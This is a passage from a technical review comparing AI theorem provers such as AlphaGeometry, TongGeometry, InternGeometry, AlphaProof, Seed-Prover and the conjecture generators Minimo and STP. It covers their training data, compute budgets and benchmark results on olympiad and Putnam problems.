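HAGeo shows that a fast engine and a short list of human-written heuristics can match or beat what AlphaGeometry got from 100 million theorems. These results don't show that AlphaGeometry's network chooses worse points than chance, because Duan and colleagues cut its beam from 512 to 16 to fit the time limit. HAGeo's engine is also faster and can prove that two differently named points are the same point, which AlphaGeometry's cannot. The comparison between random points and heuristics is cleaner because both use the same engine, and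 there the choice of points clearly matters.

### Using human problems to guide the generator

Other developers kept the synthetic theorems but let human problems influence which ones the generator produces. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes TongGeometry, whose generator follows statistics from 196 human-written olympiad problems. The generator ran on 10,368 processor cores for 30 days, or about 7.5 million core-hours, close to AlphaGeometry's 7.2 million. It found 6.7 billion problems that need auxiliary constructions, 4.1 billion of them symmetric, compared with AlphaGeometry's 9 million problems that need auxiliary constructions.

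Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two existing language models on this data. One proposes constructions, and the other estimates how many steps remain, which helps choose where to continue the search. TongGeometry's engine alone solves 18 of the 30 IMO problems. Adding the first model raises the score to 28, and adding the second as well raises it to 30. Each problem took at most 38 minutes on a machine with 32 processor cores and one consumer graphics card.

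On a further 225 olympiad problems, TongGeometry solved 101 with its engine alone and 183 with both models. AlphaGeometry solved 74 without its network and 102 with it. TongGeometry's models added almost three times as many solutions, which suggests that better training data can still make a large difference. But the test favours TongGeometry because the 225 problems come from the same pool that supplied the statistics for its generator, although its developers report that none of them appears in the training data. The systems also differ in the amount of data and in their starting models, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of human guidance.

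With human guidance, TongGeometry produced problems that people consider worth setting in competitions. A former IMO gold medallist and a member of the Chinese national team reviewed a batch of its problems, and the developers submitted ten to two competitions. One became the only geometry problem in the Beijing section of a national contest in 2024, and two reached the shortlist of an American olympiad. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) have since published a version of the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

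### Thirteen thousand examples

*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that InternGeometry, a system from Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions, solves 44 of the 50 IMO problems after training on 13,000 examples. AlphaGeometry2 was trained on about 300 million, and SeedGeometry, another specialized system, solved 43 problems after training on 230 million. These results seem at first to make huge synthetic datasets unnecessary.

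InternGeometry starts from a general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The model reasons in ordinary language and then either adds a point or states an intermediate claim for the engine to prove. It reads the engine's output and continues for up to 200 steps, while a memory module condenses the earlier exchanges. Without the intermediate claims, the score falls to 35.

Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 7,000 worked examples, which they made by translating existing problems into the geometry language. The model then solved 22 of the 50 problems. Next, they generated 6,000 new problems from random diagrams and trained the model on them with RL, which doubled the score to 44.

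The program adjusts the difficulty of the synthetic problems as the model improves. The reward is either 0 or 1, and training compares each attempt with the average attempt. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average size of the learning signal is 2√(p(1 − p)). This equals 1 when p is one half, but only about 0.2 when p is 1%, because nearly all attempts then fail and there is little to compare. The program therefore makes problems harder when the average reward exceeds one half and easier when it falls below. With the same amount of training, easy problems alone gave a score of 29 and hard problems alone gave 24. Using the same 6,000 problems in no particular order gave 38.

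The figure of 13,000 examples understates the amount of training data, because each problem in the RL stage produces many long attempts. The total comes to 1.91 billion training tokens. This is about 520 times less than in AlphaGeometry2's longest training runs, whereas the number of examples is about 23,000 times smaller. Neither figure includes the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model, which presumably used far more text. InternGeometry also needs a lot of computing power to solve a problem. It makes up to 256 attempts, which average 89,600 tokens each, or about 23 million tokens if it uses them all. Its engine also has additional theorems, and Zhao and colleagues do not report what that engine solves alone.

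Even so, InternGeometry is good evidence that human text can replace most of the synthetic theorems. AlphaGeometry2's pretrained model lost its early advantage during training on 200 billion tokens of geometry, but a developer who stops after 2 billion can still benefit from pretraining. InternGeometry is also evidence that synthetic problems are valuable, since 6,000 of them, at the right difficulty, raised the model's score from 22 to 44.

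### The comparison that is missing

| System | Training data | Computing power for solving | Of 30 | Of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine | None | Laptop, up to 5 minutes per problem | 21 | – |
| HAGeo | None | 64 processor cores | 28 | – |
| AlphaGeometry | 100 million synthetic theorems | 4 graphics processors per problem, 10,000 shared ordinary processors | 25 (24 after correction) | 27 |
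| TongGeometry | 6.7 billion synthetic problems, guided by 196 human ones; existing language models | 32 processor cores, 1 graphics card | 30 | – |
| AlphaGeometry2 | About 300 million synthetic theorems; some networks pretrained on human mathematics | Several parallel searches on Google's AI chips | 30 | 42 |
| InternGeometry | 7,000 translated and 6,000 synthetic problems; pretrained language model | Up to 256 attempts of 200 steps | – | 44 |

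The scores do not rise in step with the number of synthetic theorems, but they are hard to interpret because every row from 2024 onwards with a new source of constructions also has a new engine, a different search budget or both. An experiment to isolate the effect of the theorems would fix the engine and the number of attempts and change only the source of constructions, comparing random choice, HAGeo's heuristics, a network trained from scratch and a pretrained one. Trinh and colleagues came closest, scoring 18 with heuristics and 25 with the network on the same engine, but their heuristics were weaker than HAGeo's.

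Such an experiment would also need harder problems, since two systems now solve all 30 of the original ones. AlphaGeometry2 solved only 20 of 30 hard problems that experts shortlisted for the IMO but that never appeared there. On the 22 problems in the highest difficulty range of HAGeo's 409-problem test, HAGeo solved 2, while adding random points and the reduced AlphaGeometry each solved none. Duan and colleagues did not run AlphaGeometry2 on that test, so it is unclear whether a network trained on 300 million theorems beats good heuristics on the hardest problems.

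## How does AlphaProof learn from human problems and its own proofs?

AlphaGeometry's training data came from an engine that can list every consequence of a diagram within minutes. Lean has no such engine for algebra, number theory or combinatorics, so AlphaProof instead starts with statements, most of them based on problems that people wrote, and searches for proofs. Its network has 3 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as AlphaGeometry's. The network takes the current state of a Lean proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

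### Learning from people first

Hubert and colleagues pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, going through the material roughly 50 times. They left out all Lean code, which kept formal proofs of the test problems out of the training data.

The network learned Lean from about 300,000 steps that the developers extracted from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. The tactics in these steps come to about 5 million tokens, or one for every 60,000 tokens of pretraining text. Fine-tuning on them took only about 10 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's specialized AI chips running for a day). Besides tactics, the network learned to estimate how many steps remain in a proof, because a finished proof shows how many were left at each point.

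In the next stage, reinforcement learning, AlphaProof needs problems to attempt. Theorem proving, unlike Go, has no single starting position that leads to all the others. For example, a search for a proof of Euclid's theorem leads to smaller claims about primes and factorials, and would hardly ever reach an inequality between four real numbers. People had formalized so few problems in Lean that the developers turned to the many written in ordinary language.

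### Turning a million problems into eighty million

The developers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into Lean. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini used this written reasoning as a guide to produce reasoning for the other translations, which gave about 7,000 training examples.

The developers then ran the translator on problems for which they already had a correct Lean version. AlphaProof, with a small compute budget, tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the correct one. Whenever it succeeded, the translation became a training example for the translator, which expanded the set to about 70,000 examples.

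Lean experts judged 60% of the translator's first attempts correct on 50 representative IMO problems. The rate was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. Expert checks matter because automatic scores can be much too high. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) reports that another translator, with a published accuracy of 97%, was right only 67% of the time when a Lean expert checked it.

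AlphaProof's translator turned about 1 million human problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Many of these must be mistranslations, given the translator's accuracy, but a mistranslation is still a precise mathematical statement that is worth trying to prove or disprove.

Suppose a contest asks for the smallest value of n² − 4n + 5, where n is a whole number. The expression equals (n − 2)² + 1, so the answer is 1, at n = 2. Now suppose the translator declares n to be one of Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0, a convention that *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the paper on a later prover from ByteDance, lists among Lean's pitfalls. The formal expression then has different values from the intended one:

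| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Value in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

This translation declares n a natural number, and Lean replaces any negative result of natural-number subtraction with 0. So n² − 4n is never negative, n² − 4n + 5 is at least 5, and AlphaProof can disprove the claim that the smallest value is 1. Lean can check the disproof, and its steps are valid training data. Another of the 80 translations may declare n an integer, in which case AlphaProof has to find the intended proof by completing the square.

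Mistranslations do matter when someone wants an answer to the original question. Seed-Prover 1.5's developers tried it on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found that some of its proofs were of trivial or simplified versions created by faulty formalization.

Translation was also expensive. It took about 100,000 TPU-days over the whole project, more than the RL that followed.

### Proving and disproving

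For each attempt, a scheduling program called the matchmaker picks a statement and randomly chooses, with equal probability, whether AlphaProof should try to prove it or disprove it by proving its negation. This is important because many of the translations are faulty. An attempt to prove a false statement can only run out of time, whereas a disproof provides verified steps to learn from.

Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that need separate proofs, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. A proof by induction, for example, has a base case and a step from n to n + 1. If these take 2 and 6 further tactics, the score after the split is −6. If each took 4, the score would be −4, although the total number of tactics is the same. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage splits into parts of similar difficulty.

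AlphaProof finds proofs by tree search. The network proposes six tactics for the current state, Lean runs them, and the search keeps those that work. Each leads to a new state, where the process can repeat. To choose where to continue, the search starts from the original statement and, at each state s, follows the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

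Q measures how promising the tactic looks. If the proof is estimated to need k more steps, Q is 0.99 to the power k − 1, which is 1 for one step and about 0.91 for ten. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has followed this tactic, and N(s) is the total for all tactics at that state. The second term is larger for tactics that the search has tried less often. The factor c(s) starts close to zero and grows with the number of visits, which makes the search more likely to try other tactics after a long time at one state.

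P comes from the probability the network gave the tactic, but Hubert and colleagues flatten these probabilities almost completely. With their settings, a tactic with a 1% probability gets about 98% as much weight as one with a 100% probability. These probabilities therefore mainly affect which six tactics the network proposes.

When a goal has split into several parts, the search first explores the unproved part that looks hardest, since the proof needs all of them. Unlike a Go program, which has to commit to a move, the search can return to any earlier state until its budget runs out.

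The steps of successful proofs and disproofs become training examples, and the developers discard failed searches. Each training batch takes 90% of its examples from AlphaProof's own results and 10% from Mathlib, so human proofs are part of the training from beginning to end. Over a million batches of 4,096 examples each, the average Mathlib proof step would appear nearly 1,400 times.

The matchmaker concentrates on statements at the edge of AlphaProof's ability, much as InternGeometry's training program does. A statement that AlphaProof has proved in some recent attempts but not others gets full weight. One that it keeps failing to prove gets a tenth of that weight, and one that it has proved 12 times in a row gets a thousandth. Statements that AlphaProof has disproved drop out, which limits the time wasted on bad translations.

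### What reinforcement learning added

The main RL phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Training started from the fine-tuned network, and scores on held-out problems rose throughout. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 rounds of search each. Earlier versions of the network could not reach that level even with far more search.

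AlphaProof learned a lot from its own proofs that it had not learned from imitating Mathlib. But Hubert and colleagues report no version that skipped pretraining or Mathlib, so their results do not show whether RL could have succeeded without human text and proofs. RL needs some successes to learn from, and the fine-tuned network provided the first ones.

### Training on variants of a single problem

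The same difficulty recurs with any problem that AlphaProof can't solve. Further RL on that problem alone would produce only failures, which contribute no training examples. Test-time RL avoids this by generating easier or related problems, so that AlphaProof can learn from the ones it solves.

Gemini writes most of the variants, following a set of 791 examples. It may simplify or generalize the problem, suggest an intermediate claim, or look for an analogy. Other programs systematically alter the assumptions and conclusions. The most promising variants are used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands in total. AlphaProof starts with the network from the main RL phase and trains it on these variants and the original problem.

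Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO can show how a variant might help. It gives four numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1

A natural simplification of the problem is to prove that (a + 2b) aᵃbᵇ < 1 for only two numbers, with a ≥ b > 0 and a + b = 1. A standard theorem on weighted averages gives aᵃbᵇ ≤ a² + b², so it is enough to show that (a + 2b)(a² + b²) < 1. Since a + b = 1, the right side equals (a + b)³. Subtracting the left side from this gives b(a² + 2ab − b²), which is positive because a ≥ b. The same plan works for the full problem, and AlphaProof's published proof follows it. A prover that had found the plan on the two-number version would be more likely to try it on the original.

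### Results by computing budget

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had formalized: miniF2F, a collection of mainly high-school contest problems; 258 past IMO problems, none of them geometry; and 189 held-out problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Computing per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO | Held-out Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
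| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The extra computing power makes it hard to say how much the variants contribute. Extending search from 2 minutes to 12 hours multiplies the computing power used by 360 and adds about 11 percentage points on the two harder tests. Moving from there to the longest test-time RL multiplies it by a further 1,000 and adds about 15 points. For each tenfold increase in computing power, search gained a little over 4 points and test-time RL about 5. Hubert and colleagues don't report results for search alone with 500 TPU-days, which would be the fair comparison. Test-time RL may just keep improving at budgets where search alone would level off.

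AlphaProof's success rate also varied widely by subject. With the most compute tested, it solved 75.7% of the past IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, so the training set may have contained fewer faithfully translated combinatorics problems. Alternatively, combinatorics may be harder to prove in Lean, however good the data is.

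The web text used for pretraining may have included informal solutions to some of these old problems, although the developers removed anything too similar to the test problems from the material for translation. A new contest is a better test because its solutions could not have been in the pretraining text.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training and settings before the organizers released the problems of the 2024 IMO. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. AlphaProof earned 21 of the points, with full marks on two algebra problems and one number theory problem. These included the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two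 mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions by the official rules.

Unlike contestants, the systems started from problems that people had translated into formal language, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). After a day, experts had still not managed to state one of the combinatorics problems in Lean. In a side experiment, though, the automatic translator correctly formalized the three problems that AlphaProof solved, so human translation may not have been essential for its score.

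AlphaProof also had help finding answers. Some problems ask for all numbers or functions with a certain property, and a Lean proof can't begin until someone has proposed an answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, generated 500 candidates for each of these problems, and the correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong ones for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

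Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of test-time RL on many chips, whereas human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. The result is good evidence that AlphaProof could prove new and very hard statements, but much weaker evidence that it could compete under the conditions human contestants face.

### Human input at each of the five points

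People wrote Lean and Mathlib, which give AlphaProof its rules and vocabulary, and AlphaProof can use Mathlib's theorems in its own proofs. For example, its solution to the 2020 inequality starts by citing Mathlib's theorem on weighted averages, so it did not have to rediscover that result. DeepMind also wrote about 100 elementary theorems and several tactics to fill gaps in the library.

Most of AlphaProof's problem statements come from the million human-written problems, and people had formalized about 3,500 others by hand. A model generates the variants used in test-time RL, but each set starts from a human-written problem.

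AlphaProof's human-written example proofs came from Mathlib, both in fine-tuning and during reinforcement learning. The store of its own recent proofs holds up to 60 million steps, 200 times as many as the Mathlib set.

General text entered through the 300 billion tokens of pretraining, and again through Gemini, which translated problems, guessed answers and wrote variants.

AlphaProof depended least on people for checking proofs. Lean's kernel did the checking, so the system could learn from millions of proofs that no person had written.

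### The same recipe on a small budget

In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt AlphaProof's method with public data. They pretrained a network on 10 billion tokens of mathematical web text, fine-tuned it on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and then trained it with reinforcement learning for 45 hours on about 97,000 autoformalized statements. The resulting prover solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems in up to 16 attempts, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power.

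AlphaProof solved 96.3% with two minutes of search. AlphaProof and NanoProof had nearly the same amount of human Lean proof to learn from, so the gap must come mostly from other differences. AlphaProof had 30 times as much pretraining text, about 800 times as many problems, and far more computing power. Kripner and Straka also tried adding 64 million tokens of Lean code from public repositories before fine-tuning, and saw no improvement. This was a single small experiment, but it suggests that a lack of human Lean code did not cause the gap.

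### Provers built on language models

Most later provers start from a large language model that someone else pretrained. They can write informal reasoning before or between pieces of Lean, which AlphaProof's network does not do.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses RL to learn to break a theorem into smaller goals. It scored 88.9% on miniF2F but, by Hubert and colleagues' count, only 5.3% on the held-out Putnam problems. Goedel-Prover-V2, which is trained on synthetic data and on correcting its own proofs, scored 88.1% on miniF2F. Its 32-billion-parameter version solved 86 of the 660 problems in the full PutnamBench, with 64 attempts at each. Anyone can download the weights of both provers, but Kripner and Straka point out that the developers of such provers have not released their training data.

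ByteDance's provers did much better on undergraduate problems. The first, described in *Seed-Prover* (2025), proved 201 of 657 PutnamBench problems in the setting that used the least compute. It also proved 121 of 155 past IMO problems, although DeepMind used a different selection.

Seed-Prover 1.5 started from the earlier model, which was trained further on synthetic examples of how to use Lean, Python and a search tool for Mathlib. It then went through RL on problems from public collections and formalized textbooks, some at graduate level. The reward was 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and −1 for anything else. The training set excluded problems that the model could already prove easily or could not prove at all, and its success rate on the remaining training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%.

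After this training, the prover solved 359 of the 660 PutnamBench problems by itself. The full system solved 580. It adds a model based on ByteDance's general language model, which writes a proof in ordinary language, and another model that turns that proof into a Lean outline with gaps for the prover to fill. It can also split a problem repeatedly and search for many hours, so the informal proofs do not account for all 221 additional solutions. But the gain suggests that a general model's knowledge of informal mathematics is very useful even when every final proof has to be in Lean.

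Harmonic's Aristotle keeps more of AlphaProof's design. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes it as a fine-tuned proof-search model with tree search and an added system for informal reasoning, and credits it with gold-medal performance at the 2025 IMO. Aristotle solved 27 of 60 hard formalization problems in one test, compared with 31 for Aleph Prover and 19 for the general model Claude Opus 4.7 with human guidance. These figures come from *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art*, by Logical Intelligence, which makes Aleph. The selection of problems also disadvantaged Aristotle, because the test's organizer at Lean usually dropped problems that Aristotle could solve in a single query.

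### Provers without special training

By January 2026, a system could do well on competition problems without any proof-specific training of its own. *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026) describes a system built entirely on the general models Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, with access to Lean and other tools. It solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, as did AxiomProver, a company's specialized system. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, within nine hours.

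PutnamBench no longer separates the leading systems. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several developers reported solving all 672 problems in its current version in August and September 2026, one of them with the general model DeepSeek V4. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports a perfect score at an average cost of about $74 per problem, with a maximum of about $1,469. The company says on its product page, *Aleph Prover*, that it used models such as ChatGPT for some research and training tasks.

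| System | What it learned from or builds on | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 300 billion tokens of text and code, Mathlib, 80 million autoformalized statements, its own proofs | 56.1% of 189 held out |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Pretrained language model, RL on smaller goals | 5.3% of the same 189 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Pretrained language model, synthetic data, self-correction | 13.0% of 660 |
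| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Earlier Seed-Prover, synthetic examples, problem collections, textbooks, a general model's informal proofs | 87.9% of 660; 11 of 12 in 2025 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 | 12 of 12 in 2025 |
| Aleph Prover | Models such as ChatGPT, among other sources | 100% of 672 |

The older Putnam problems have well-known solutions in ordinary language, and a model's web pretraining data may include them. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the idea behind it came from a book. Kripner and Straka note that nobody outside the companies can check undisclosed pretraining data for these solutions. The 2025 results are more convincing on this point because the problems were new.

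*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes DeepMind's successor system, AlphaProof Nexus, in which AI agents write and revise proof outlines in Lean and use AlphaProof to prove the smaller claims. On research problems, which are a harder test, the system has resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

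## Can a prover invent its own problems outside geometry?

AlphaProof and most later provers rely on problems that people wrote. AlphaGeometry's generator did without them, and Trinh and colleagues think the same method could work in other fields. They list four ingredients that a field would need:

1. a formal implementation of its objects and definitions
2. a sampler that produces random premises
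3. a symbolic engine that derives facts from the premises
4. a traceback procedure that finds the premises behind each fact

Trinh and colleagues describe formalizations of combinatorics as very nascent, which makes its objects hard to represent and therefore hard to sample. A geometry program can build millions of diagrams from one short list of constructions, but a combinatorics problem often has its own game, board or seating plan, so a sampler would have to invent a new setting each time and state it precisely. Even Lean experts struggled to state the setting precisely for one of the 2024 IMO problems.

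Algebra is better off, because Mathlib already defines numbers, polynomials and groups. But most of algebra lacks an engine that can list every fact within its reach. AlphaGeometry's engine can do this because its statements are about the points in the diagram. With ten points, there are only 120 sets of three that might lie on a line and 210 sets of four that might lie on a circle. The number of algebraic facts has no such limit. For example, x ≥ 1 implies x + 1 ≥ 2, x² ≥ 1, x³ + x ≥ 2 and so on forever. An engine that stopped early would have a long list of minor variations and no obvious way to pick out the interesting ones. Some parts of algebra do have complete methods, such as Gaussian elimination for linear equations, but each covers a narrow class of problems. Trinh and colleagues add that building a strong engine takes deep expertise in its field, so developers would have to repeat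 much of the work for each new subject.

One partial substitute is to start from existing proofs. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LeanNavigator, which explores other routes through Mathlib's proofs and records the new statements it reaches. It produced 4.7 million theorems, or about 1 billion tokens. That is many times the size of the human-written library, but the method still needs that library as a starting point.

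### Learning to pose problems

Another approach is to train a conjecturer, a model that proposes new statements for a prover to attempt. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of a machine that poses mathematical questions to Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician of the 1970s, which conjectured that every whole number has a unique factorization into primes. Lenat's program judged its conjectures by numerical evidence and a set of principles, and did not try to prove them.

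*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) explains why a prover that learns by self-play would need a conjecturer. Suppose two versions of a prover compete to prove 100 library theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Once both versions can prove the 100 theorems, every match is a draw, because no small improvement brings Goldbach's conjecture within reach. To keep learning, the prover needs a conjecturer to supply new statements that are only slightly too hard for it now and useful for eventually proving Goldbach's conjecture.

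*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) cites Wang and Deng (2020) for the finding that synthetic theorems are generally useful for training provers. The systems below also train the conjecturer, using the prover's results.

### Starting from the axioms

Minimo, a system by Poesia and colleagues, starts with a randomly initialized network and the axioms of one field (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory). The same network writes conjectures and guides the search for proofs.

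An untrained network would normally write gibberish, so a program works out which symbols could come next in a well-formed statement, and the network chooses one. Minimo's first conjectures are therefore well-formed, but most are false, such as 2 + 1 = 0. In each round, it writes 200 conjectures and tries to prove each one. It proves only 10 to 20% of the first batch.

The failed searches are useful too. While trying to prove 2 + 1 = 0, Minimo may derive 2 + 1 = 3. It then stores this result with its proof as a true conjecture, as if it had been the goal. A single search can yield hundreds of such theorems. When the researchers removed this step, the conjecturer eventually proposed only easy statements.

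Minimo measures a theorem's difficulty by how unlikely its proof is under the current network. It labels the hardest tenth of theorems "hard" and the easiest half "trivial", and trains the conjecturer to write statements that match a given label. It can then give the conjecturer the "hard" label to generate hard problems, and what counts as hard changes as the prover improves.

Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds. The proofs of Minimo's own conjectures became longer in all three fields.

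| Field | Average steps, early | Average steps, late | Longest proof, early | Longest proof, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Minimo also became better at proving theorems that people had chosen, though it never trained on them. The tests were 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, an introduction to Lean. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m rather than n.

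Minimo trains on no human text, problems or proofs, so it is a close mathematical counterpart to AlphaGo Zero. Humans supply only the axioms, the formal language and the rules for taking a proof step. The system is also tiny, with five rounds of 200 conjectures. This is enough to show that a loop of conjecturing and proving can start without human examples, but it gives little evidence of how far the loop could go with AlphaProof's computing power.

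### Starting from a pretrained prover

Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) works in Lean and Isabelle, another proof assistant. For the Lean version, they started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a language model already trained to write Lean proofs. They then trained it to make conjectures, using pairs of Mathlib theorems that are in the same file and whose proofs use the same lemma. The model learned to write the second theorem when given the lemma and the first theorem with its proof.

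Each round of self-play then has four steps:

1. The conjecturer receives a theorem that the prover has already proved, with a lemma from the proof, and writes a related statement.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each selected conjecture and at each human-derived problem it has not yet solved.
3. Lean checks the attempts, and the prover trains on correct proofs of statements that it proves less than half the time.
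4. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover proved between 1 and 8 times out of 32, provided that the proof used the lemma.

The last step rewards conjectures that are barely within the prover's reach. Without them, the prover can run out of correct proofs to learn from. At one point in the Isabelle experiment, the model wrote 2.5 million proofs for about 79,000 unsolved problems, and only 131 were correct. But it could prove at least 47% of its own conjectures.

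The Lean version ran for 48 rounds and generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problems, compared with about 13% for the best earlier system. No system could prove all of them, because many are faulty translations or lack a necessary assumption. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unsolved problems by hand and found that only 7 were provable. If that sample is typical, a perfect prover would prove about 54% of the collection.

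The earlier system used a different model, so the doubling doesn't measure the effect of the conjectures alone. Two other comparisons are more informative. With 3,200 attempts per problem on miniF2F, DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning reached 54.9% and STP reached 65.0% from the same starting model. When Dong and Ma retrained the final model with and without the generated conjectures, including them added 2 to 3 percentage points on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, so the conjectures also helped modestly with problems written by others. STP solved only 8 of 644 PutnamBench problems, far fewer than later provers.

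STP depends on human-written mathematics much more than Minimo does. Its starting model had learned from human text, and Mathlib supplied examples of proofs and related theorems. Its chain of conjectures starts from the LeanWorkbook problems, which are human-written problems that were formalized automatically. STP expands a human problem set, and its results don't show that a prover could do without one.

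### Inventing a step instead of a problem

In *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, Gauthier and Urban (2025) kept the problems fixed and trained a network to invent the key idea for each proof. The 16,197 problems come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), and each is to prove that two programs produce the same sequence.

For example, one program adds up the numbers from 1 to x, and a faster one computes (x² + x)/2. An automatic prover called Z3 can handle the arithmetic but needs a statement to use induction on. If v(x) is the sum, a suitable statement is x² + x = 2v(x). It is true for x = 0, and replacing x with x + 1 adds 2x + 2 to both sides, so it is true for every x. Choosing this statement is like adding a point in geometry, because the statement isn't in the original problem.

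The system began by trying short formulas without any learning, which solved 2,506 problems. A small neural network then trained on these solutions and proposed 240 new candidates for every problem. Z3 tested each candidate for a fifth of a second, and the shortest successful ones became training data for the next round. After about 460 rounds over three months on one machine with four graphics cards, the system had solved 5,565 problems.

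Standard provers solved 2,265 problems with up to a minute for each, but that baseline is too weak. Gauthier and Urban also tried simple hand-designed induction formulas, which brought the total for conventional methods to 5,079. The learning system solved 1,272 problems that those methods missed but failed on 786 that they solved, so its overall lead is about 10%.

Useful ideas spread quickly through the training data. One discovery was a relation between two sequences, v(x + 1) = v(x) + 2w(x), which replaces a formula containing awkwardly large numbers with a statement about differences. It appeared in one solution in round 42 and in 31 solutions by round 51.

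The network didn't train on any human proofs or text, but people designed the language for the formulas, the rules that discard unpromising ones, and Z3. They also collected the sequences, although an earlier self-learning system wrote the programs that compute them. So "from scratch" fairly describes how the network learned to find induction statements, but the system didn't choose its own problems.

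### True, difficult and dull

A conjecturer that learns to produce difficult statements can do so without finding any new mathematics. In group theory, Minimo's early conjectures included e = e, where e is the identity, the element that changes nothing when multiplied. By the last round, its conjecture with the longest proof was that, for every g,

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Multiplying by e has no effect, and (g⁻¹)² = e by assumption, so both sides equal e. Minimo's proof took nine steps because the statement contains unnecessary terms.

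Poesia and colleagues attribute this to Minimo's fixed library. Mathematicians name useful concepts, prove lemmas about them and then cite those lemmas in later proofs. Minimo starts every proof from the axioms, and a proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them. Minimo would therefore be unable to prove deep theorems, but it can easily make a problem slightly harder by padding the statement.

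STP can use Mathlib's lemmas, but some of its conjectures are odd too. It turned the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 into the claim that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the new statement is weaker than the original. Dong and Ma suggest that it may still help the model connect algebra with number theory. But a training set full of such statements would waste most of the computing power.

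STP uses two measures against this. First, it divides the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of the conjecture and discards the fifth with the lowest ratios, because a long statement with a short proof is probably needlessly complicated. Second, it gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unsolved problems in LeanWorkbook, to prevent a shift from calculus to number theory, which is easier. Human problems therefore still determine the balance of topics, even when the statements are new. Onda and colleagues nevertheless list a drift towards particular topics among STP's weaknesses.

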